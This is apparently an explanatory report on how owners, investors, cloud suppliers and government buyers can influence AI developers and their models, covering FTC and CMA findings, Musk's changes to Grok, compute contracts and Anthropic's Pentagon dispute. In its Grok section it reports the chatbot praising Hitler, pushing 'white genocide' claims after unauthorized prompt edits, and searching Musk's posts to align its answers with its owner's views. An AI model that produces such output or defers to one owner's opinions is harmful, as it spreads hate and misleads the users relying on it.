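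In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. By January 2025, when FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. According to the report, the investors gained significant equity and, in several cases, a share of the developer's revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion.

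Consultation rights varied between partnerships. At least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff also said that investors had used these rights to different degrees and that the rights differed in how far they could affect a developer's daily operations. As examples of board ties, staff cited Microsoft's former observer seat and one person who had served on both companies' boards for more than three years.

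The contract term that comes closest to affecting the model itself is a parity requirement. At least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its investor's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly. The developer could not release a new model by itself before launching it on that cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. This restricts when and where customers can get a model, but does not affect the model's content. Staff gave no example of a developer delaying a launch because of the term, and they anonymized the contracts, so outsiders cannot check it against actual release dates.

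The FTC's commissioners agreed to publish the findings, but Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected to a section on how the partnerships might affect future competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that section speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He praised what the companies' documents had added to public knowledge and did not dispute the descriptions of the contracts, so his objection does not affect the findings on equity and consultation.

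### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied one of these partnerships in more depth. UK merger law recognizes three increasing levels of control over a company. An outside party with *material influence* can affect the company's policy, one with de facto control can determine that policy, and one with a controlling interest has legal control. "Policy" here means the company's behavior in the marketplace, including its strategy and commercial aims, so the CMA can find that an outside party influences a developer's policy without finding that it influences how the developer's model answers.

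The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but not de facto control. Because Microsoft's level of control had not risen, the CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA considered three sources of influence.

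Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal rights. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor, such as rights over the terms of its own investment. Agreements from 2019 and 2021 allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority nonetheless found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion in a round that brought in other large investors.

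The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned to OpenAI during the 2023 crisis without Microsoft's support, but that Microsoft had not driven events and its views on the new directors were not decisive.

The CMA also considered Microsoft's supply of computing power. For years OpenAI could buy it only from Microsoft, which the CMA thought let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. Changes to that arrangement in January 2025 supported the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

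The third source was Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology and the terms that restricted how OpenAI could sell it. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI also discussed a deal to put ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have accepted that one.

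The abandoned collaboration is the best example in either document of an investor influencing a deployment decision, but the CMA withheld much of its evidence as commercially confidential, including details that might show why OpenAI dropped the plan. The other company then built its own product with OpenAI's models as an ordinary customer. If Microsoft did cause the change, it prevented a partnership but did not keep the model off the market. Its power also came from the commercial contract, which an investor could negotiate without owning shares.

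Neither authority reported a case in which an investor changed a model's training, refusals or specification. The CMA found that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue, and OpenAI told the CMA that it alone divides resources between research, safety work and products. This evidence is useful, but both companies had interests in the outcome. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had material influence over it, but later described several ways Microsoft could put pressure on it. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019, but this admission carried little risk because it was by then too late for the CMA to review the 2019 deal.

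Both authorities were also looking for harm to competition, so they would have noticed an investor blocking a rival's access to a model much sooner than an executive asking for milder answers about Microsoft. Their findings include no such request, but that is weaker evidence than it would be from an inquiry into model behavior.

### Asking for a report

Stockholders in a listed company can also put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. In the United States these are usually requests that directors may ignore even if a majority supports them. The securities regulator's rules have long let companies leave out proposals about ordinary business, which encourages stockholders to ask for a report or a committee instead of a change to a product. Several such proposals in 2023 and 2024 concerned AI.

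| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 18% |
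| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | 36% |

All five proposals failed. At Meta, the proposal could not pass once chief executive Mark Zuckerberg opposed it, because his super-voting shares gave him about 61 percent of the votes. The 17 percent cast in favor was a large part of the votes he did not control. Page and Brin have a similar position at Alphabet. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its results better reflect what investors as a whole wanted.

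A defeated proposal can still influence managers who want to avoid a larger protest the next year. Microsoft promised an annual report on responsible AI in July 2023, as part of voluntary commitments to the White House. It published the first one in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote, so the timing doesn't show that the vote prompted it. None of these votes has a known effect on how a model behaves.

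### Elon Musk and Grok

Unlike these investors, Elon Musk runs the company whose staff write the prompts and choose the training data. He founded that company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, which he also runs and controls, has owned xAI since February 2026. Grok answers questions on X, the social network Musk bought in 2022, where users could see him complain about an answer and then check whether it changed.

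In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning." Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). This is unusually good evidence that Musk's control reached the model's behavior, because he announced the change beforehand, it came within hours, and the new answer matched his own opinion. xAI also had no other obvious reason to make the change that night.

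A suspicious answer from Grok is not always evidence of an order from Musk. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for adding the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it.

Then on May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born there, had often posted about attacks on white farmers. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person but promised to publish Grok's system prompts for public review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok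 and the age of adversarial AI* compares the February and May incidents. Their similarity raises suspicion about who wanted the changes, but there is no public evidence that Musk ordered either.

The changes in July are easier to trace. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media." Early that month, xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt, with instructions that included treating media viewpoints as biased and not avoiding well-supported claims that were politically incorrect. Users soon noticed more conservative answers, including one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental." Lucas Hansen, an outside programmer, told Fortune (2025) that the new prompt explained the shift.

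On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The company deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. It later blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Musk had asked for a less cautious chatbot, but there is no sign that he wanted it to behave this way. A chief executive can have a prompt rewritten in a day, but nobody may know what else the new wording changes until people use the chatbot.

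The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how journalists at the New York Times tried to measure the changes. They put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface. To recreate earlier versions, they used the system prompts that xAI had applied on different dates. This makes the prompt a likely cause of the differences, though this method cannot capture everything that changed in the model's training between those dates.

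Musk's complaints changed Grok's answers, but only partly in the way he wanted. According to FlowingData (2025), more than half the answers had moved to the right by July 11, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, answers had grown more conservative since May except after the first update that followed the Hitler posts.

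Some of Grok's deference to Musk may have arisen without an order. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the programmer Simon Willison discovered, in the month Grok 4 was released, that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Willison found no instruction to do so in the prompt. He suspected that the model had inferred whose opinion to look up from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. The company gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt to stop the searches. If that is right, ownership affected the model's answers through the information the model had about its owner, without anyone using a control right.

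A later test suggests that sources, as well as prompts, affect Grok's answers. In October 2026 researchers at Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok to choose between candidates in nearly 500 elections. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of them. Without access to the web, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The search results, and Grok's choice among them, may therefore have strongly influenced the recommendations. The researchers also found that some queries included extra instructions hidden from users, which makes it harder to tell what xAI intended, despite its promise to publish the prompts.

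### Votes or command

Musk did not use his votes to change any of these prompts, and stockholders did not discuss them at any meeting. The February incident shows that an employee with no controlling stake could change Grok's instructions just by having access to them. In July, the direct cause was Musk's authority to give xAI's staff orders, and an executive without controlling votes could have given the same order. Altman, for example, has never needed a majority of OpenAI's votes to direct its products.

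Musk's votes secure his position as chief executive, and the votes and the office together make a much stronger control right than either does alone. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman because he did not control them, whereas directors who object to Musk's instructions have no realistic way to remove him. His staff know this, so they cannot expect a board to protect them if they refuse an order, and they have less reason to wait for the next chief executive.

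At Alphabet, Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept their voting majority. No known change to Google's Gemini models came from those votes. When Brin wanted more influence over Gemini, he went back to working on it with the engineers. Anthropic's founders are closer to Musk's position, since Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company and can also help cast its 50.1 percent of the votes. But four of the seven founders have to agree, and the trust elects most of the directors, so neither of them has Musk's freedom to ignore a board.

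The fourth question from the start, whether the developer would have done the same anyway, is hard to answer at xAI because Musk largely makes the developer's decisions. He also had a commercial reason to make Grok different from its competitors. Fox News reported that he promoted Grok 4.20 by praising its flat "No" to the question of whether America is on stolen land and comparing it with other chatbots' more qualified answers. A different chief executive might also have sought conservative customers, but would have been less likely to overrule an answer about the greatest threat to civilization overnight.

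### One percent with a board seat

The Chinese state has sought influence over internet companies through much smaller holdings. State-backed funds buy about 1 percent of a company's subsidiary and receive rights that an ordinary 1 percent holder would not have. Chinese policy documents call these holdings *special management shares*, and the foreign press often calls them golden shares. In April 2021, a company backed by a fund of China's internet regulator took 1 percent of an important domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A year earlier, a similar investor had taken 1 percent of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo and also received a board seat. Another bought into an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023.

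A director who represents the state and holds one of three board seats can be outvoted every time, so the seat's power depends on what else comes with it. Press reports have described special rights over content at ByteDance's Chinese platforms. The state can also suspend an app or withdraw a license, so the other directors would be unwise to treat its representative as an ordinary minority director. The state would keep most of this leverage if it sold its shares.

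These arrangements began with news and video platforms, before chatbots became widespread. ByteDance now also makes the chatbot Doubao, but no public record connects a state-appointed director to a change in how it answers. Such a change would be hard to attribute to the shares, because Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. In January 2025, the chatbot from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, although no state fund was known to hold a special share in the company.

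## Ownership of the computing power

Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but they own many of the computers that train and run Claude. A developer needs specialized chips for months to train a model, and more chips afterwards to answer users' messages. Most developers rent this computing power from cloud companies, which own the data centers.

The owner decides who gets scarce machines and when. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts, according to the FTC staff report. Large customers may have to wait too. The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly. Anthropic's main suppliers also build competing models, and Anthropic warns in its registration statement that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026,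 *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Owners also set prices, which rise when a developer needs machines quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones. Computing cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

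Standard cloud contracts also typically forbid illegal activity and attacks on other people's systems, and they let the provider suspend a customer who breaks these rules. When a contract runs out, the provider can decline to renew it.

### What the owner can see

The owner knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second, and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. The run then takes about

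20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 calculations.

That is six times the size at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the figure would be the same whether the model refuses to help a tobacco company or writes the company's business plan. The developer chooses the training data, the training objective (what the training rewards) and the specification. The owner of the computing power normally has no right to inspect any of them, and cloud contracts restrict when it may look at a customer's files.

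A cloud company that is also a partner often learns more about the developer's technology. FTC staff found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's models or training methods. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. These cloud companies wanted the knowledge for their own products, and FTC staff reported no case in which one used it to change a partner's training.

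A cloud company could affect the training data in one way, by supplying some of it and choosing what to hand over. In at least one partnership, the developer sought data from the cloud company's own products. But a company could supply data without owning a data center.

### From withholding computers to dictating behavior

Owning the computing power a developer needs to train a model does not by itself give the owner control over what the model is trained to do. A newspaper's printing press needs electricity, but the power company does not edit the newspaper. To control the training by threatening to withhold the machines, the owner must be free to withhold them, the developer must be unable to replace them in time, and losing them must hurt the developer more than obeying would. The owner must also have some way to check that the developer obeyed.

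Hart and Moore treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. The owner of the computing power can exclude the developer from the machines but not from the weights, which the developer can copy to another data center. Moving takes work because software written for one company's chips may run badly on another's. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building a system that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

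A second supplier and a notice period both reduce what a developer loses if a supplier cuts it off. In an invented example, a developer earns $5 billion a month, gets a fifth of its computing capacity from one supplier, and needs four months to replace that supplier. If the supplier cuts it off overnight, the developer loses about 4 × $1 billion = $4 billion in sales. If the contract requires 90 days' notice, only one month is uncovered and the loss falls to $1 billion. The developer should then refuse any demand that would cost it more than $1 billion, and a demand to change how its main model behaves could easily cost more if customers dislike the result.

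Cutting off a developer can also hurt the supplier, since an idle data center earns nothing, but this protects developers less during a chip shortage. One cloud company told the FTC that its spending commitment carried limited risk because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. By the same reasoning, cutting off the partner would cost the supplier little. A supplier's threat to cut off a developer is therefore most credible when chips are scarce, which is also when the developer would find it hardest to get computing power elsewhere.

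A cutoff is also a blunt way to change one behavior, because it stops research, service to paying customers and safety testing all at once. A supplier that objected to a few answers would have to threaten far more harm than the answers caused, and the developer might not believe the threat. A smaller threat, such as slower delivery of new chips, would be easier to believe and harder for outsiders to notice.

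### Anthropic's contracts

In 2023 and 2024, cloud companies that invested in AI developers often required them to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. FTC staff cite public reports that Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. The commitments in Anthropic's 2026 filings are far larger. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated minimum for Google.

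| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches and does not fix it, or for parts it never delivers |
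| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in early 2027 |

Having four large suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. The long contracts help Anthropic less than they seem to, because a minimum payment mainly protects the seller. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines, while its own customers can often leave with little or no notice. If sales fell, Anthropic might have to ask its suppliers for easier terms, and they could ask for something in return, though there is no known case of this.

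Several suppliers also lend Anthropic money, which gives them another possible way to pressure it. The published loan conditions concern payment, delivery and revenue, and none depends on how Claude behaves. Google can defer some of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Rijo found that notes covering Anthropic's chip rent to Broadcom normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if issued during a "Breach Period." Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, so a term about conduct could exist, but Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are no evidence that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

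Anthropic is also arranging its own data centers, for which partners will provide the buildings and power and Anthropic will lease the chips. This would make it less dependent on companies that sell rival models, but it would still depend on landlords and lenders, some of whom have yet to raise the money. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $213.8 billion of the roughly $895.4 billion in total commitments covers arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions such as a partner's financing.

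### OpenAI after Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's use alone. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft take any new order for capacity before OpenAI could go elsewhere. It gave up that right when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

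By November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts with a face value of $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That total includes some upper limits as well as firm orders. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of it, or 41 percent, and Microsoft for about 34 percent. Amazon is another large supplier. The cancellation terms are mostly secret, so it is hard to tell how easily OpenAI or its suppliers could end the contracts.

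The change offers a rough test of whether Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computers had affected ChatGPT's behavior. If it had, OpenAI might have reversed some policy on refusals or tone once it could buy computing power elsewhere, but no one has traced such a reversal to the new contracts. The test is weak because Microsoft kept a large stake and a license to OpenAI's technology, and because OpenAI often changes its models for other reasons. The new contracts clearly changed how much computing power OpenAI could order and from whom.

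### Musk's claim to reclaim the machines

In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, then wrote on X that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity." In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who had studied Grok's searches for Musk's posts, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

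No publicly known contract or filing confirms such a right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. Both companies' filings do confirm, however, that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

SpaceX could use that exit without proving harm. It could leave because Musk disliked Claude's answers, because another customer offered more, or because Grok needed the chips. But it cannot leave yet. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other, so the earliest they could end is early April and late May.

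SpaceX's own statements support different answers on whether it could afford to end its current rentals. In June its lawyers told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models. By the third quarter one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two companies together provide more than half of SpaceX's income. SpaceX could replace this income if other customers are waiting, but it would be risking a large part of its revenue on finding them.

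Musk has shown at xAI that he is willing to order overnight changes to a chatbot's answers, but he has no staff at Anthropic to give such an order to. The right to end the lease is nominal for now, since there is no public sign that SpaceX has asked for a change to Claude or that Anthropic has made one to please it.

### Effects on pace, scale and behavior

The lease did let customers use Claude more, but it didn't change the model. Dario Amodei said that usage and revenue had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in early 2026, when the company had planned for 10. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) connects the resulting shortage of computing power to usage limits that had frustrated customers. Anthropic raised some of those limits as soon as it had the new machines and cited the SpaceX deal, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month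 lease*. It could hardly have raised them that quickly without the machines.

Computing power can affect behavior indirectly. A developer that is short of chips may train a smaller model or give it less time to reason, which will make the model's answers worse. Hardware can also affect behavior by accident. In August 2025 Anthropic misconfigured some servers that used Google's chips, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Neither effect lets the owner of a data center choose a model's values or what it refuses to do.

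How a developer divides its computing power internally probably matters more than who owns it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that a fifth of the computing power it had secured would go to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May that the team doing this research never received that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Doing less of this research might well affect how later models behave, but OpenAI's executives controlled that decision regardless of who owned the machines.

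### Two customers that lost service

Cloud providers have occasionally cut off customers over their use of AI. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Microsoft said it had not read the customer's files. It relied on its own business records, including records of the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft learned what to look for from the press, although the activity was on its own machines. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article, apparently to another provider. Microsoft's decision ended a service but did not alter any model, and it may not have ended the surveillance.

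A smaller case came closer to changing what a model produced. OctoML, a startup that rented out computing power, ran image models for the website Civitai. In December 2023 the news site 404 Media published internal documents in which OctoML staff worried that some of the images might count as child sexual abuse material. OctoML ended its relationship with Civitai, which had meanwhile added a safeguard meant to stop its image generator from depicting children in response to sexual prompts.

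OctoML could see the problem because it ran the image generator and handled the requests, which companies that only rent out machines usually don't do. Its concerns may not have caused the new safeguard, since reporters were questioning Civitai at the same time and the images were probably illegal anyway. At most, the case suggests that a provider can get a small customer to add a filter when it sees the outputs and the customer has no good defense of them. Anthropic and OpenAI are much larger customers, and disputes over their models' tone or politics would rarely be so one-sided.

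### Governments' power over chips

A government that owns no data centers can still withhold computing power by controlling who may buy the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries, because the chips never entered China.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The owner of a data center in a third country may therefore have to choose between serving Chinese customers and getting more of these chips.

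Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The Business Times (2026) reported this from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The estimate is plausible, but a company hurt by a rule has a reason to stress the damage. Older evidence that chips affect the pace of releases comes from the Financial Times, which reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

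A slower Moonshot would release fewer models, but the rule gives it no reason to change what they say about Tiananmen Square or anything else. It depends on who uses the computing power and how much they use. In principle, the government could grant licenses on condition that a developer test its models or add safeguards, and the right would then come closer to behavior. (The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 also used export controls, but it restricted the models, not the chips.)

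### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using cloud companies to help governments regulate AI developers. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Cloud providers would have four jobs:

- They would protect models and data centers against theft and attack.
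- They would keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power.
- They would verify some of what customers report about their activities.
- They would enforce the rules by limiting or ending service when a government requires it.

The proposal relies on information that providers mostly have already, such as billing records and chip use. Providers can often tell a large training run from ordinary use without reading the customer's data, so they can help find a developer that has failed to report a large model. A regulator would have to test the model or question the developer to learn whether the model is dangerous or breaks its specification. A developer could hide the size of a run by dividing the work among several providers, unless those providers pooled their records.

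Governments have adopted only parts of this approach. In January 2024, shortly before the paper appeared, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was still not final a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The European Union also uses the size of a training run to decide which models need extra oversight, but it requires the developer, not the cloud company, to report the run.

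In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a license to provide chips for training models if they knew the models would serve Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. It listed warning signs to check for in new customers. The November 2026 rule gives data center owners outside China a stronger reason to identify their customers, since their own chip supply can depend on who those customers are.

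## Terms set by government and corporate buyers

Governments buy AI models as well as regulate them, and as buyers they can ask for contract terms that no chip rule covers. Large companies bargain over such terms too. Any buyer can pay for a change or decline to buy, and a government can also use its other powers against a seller that refuses.

### Four things a buyer can ask for

| What the buyer asks for | How the developer provides it | Does training change? |
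| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission for more uses | Lawyers amend the contract or the usage policy | No |
| A specially trained version | Researchers give a copy of the model extra training | Yes, in that version only |
| Changed safeguards | Staff adjust filters, monitoring or access limits for that customer | No, unless the developer retrains a filter |
| A change to the general model | Researchers train the next version differently | Yes, for every customer |

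A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a model. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, which made it easier to sell to defense agencies but did not change its models. Safeguards are almost as easy to change. Microsoft lets approved business customers weaken or switch off some content filters on the OpenAI models it hosts, without changing the models' weights.

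Developers make few specially trained versions of their models because each one takes researchers' time. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, worked with OpenAI on a version of GPT-4 with extra training on US case law.

A single buyer rarely gets the general model changed, because every other customer would receive the change too, but many buyers with the same complaint have a better chance. OpenAI said it used feedback from software developers to make GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, follow formatting instructions more reliably and make fewer unnecessary edits to code. OpenAI was responding to market demand, and no customer had a right to insist on the changes.

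Permission to use a model for a task is of little use if the model refuses the task. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court did not specify whether this required a different filter or a different model.

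### Two uses Anthropic would not accept

The best-documented dispute over purchasing terms began as a disagreement about which uses of a model were permitted. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

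That fall the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

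In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24, called the company's concerns "understandable," and said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language, and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies if it refused. Alternatively, he said, the Defense Production Act could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

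Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Lawfare, no American company was previously known to have received such a designation.

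### The argument over an operational veto

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Officers planning an urgent operation would understandably dislike having to do that.

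Michael also pointed to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights," and to an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to press reports about the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

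Supporters of the government argued more broadly that Congress and the courts should set the limits on surveillance and weapons, and that a company should not add its own. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it supplies something the military depends on but keeps control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic answered that it had no way to interfere. Once the Pentagon or a contractor installs Claude on a national security system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two limits were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

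### The August ruling in California

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's actions, but in April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

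On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that the law refers to covert acts, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

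The government changed its account of the danger under questioning. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage its own product.

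Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose any vendor, so long as it did not punish the one it rejected. The ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The appeals court and the next version of Claude

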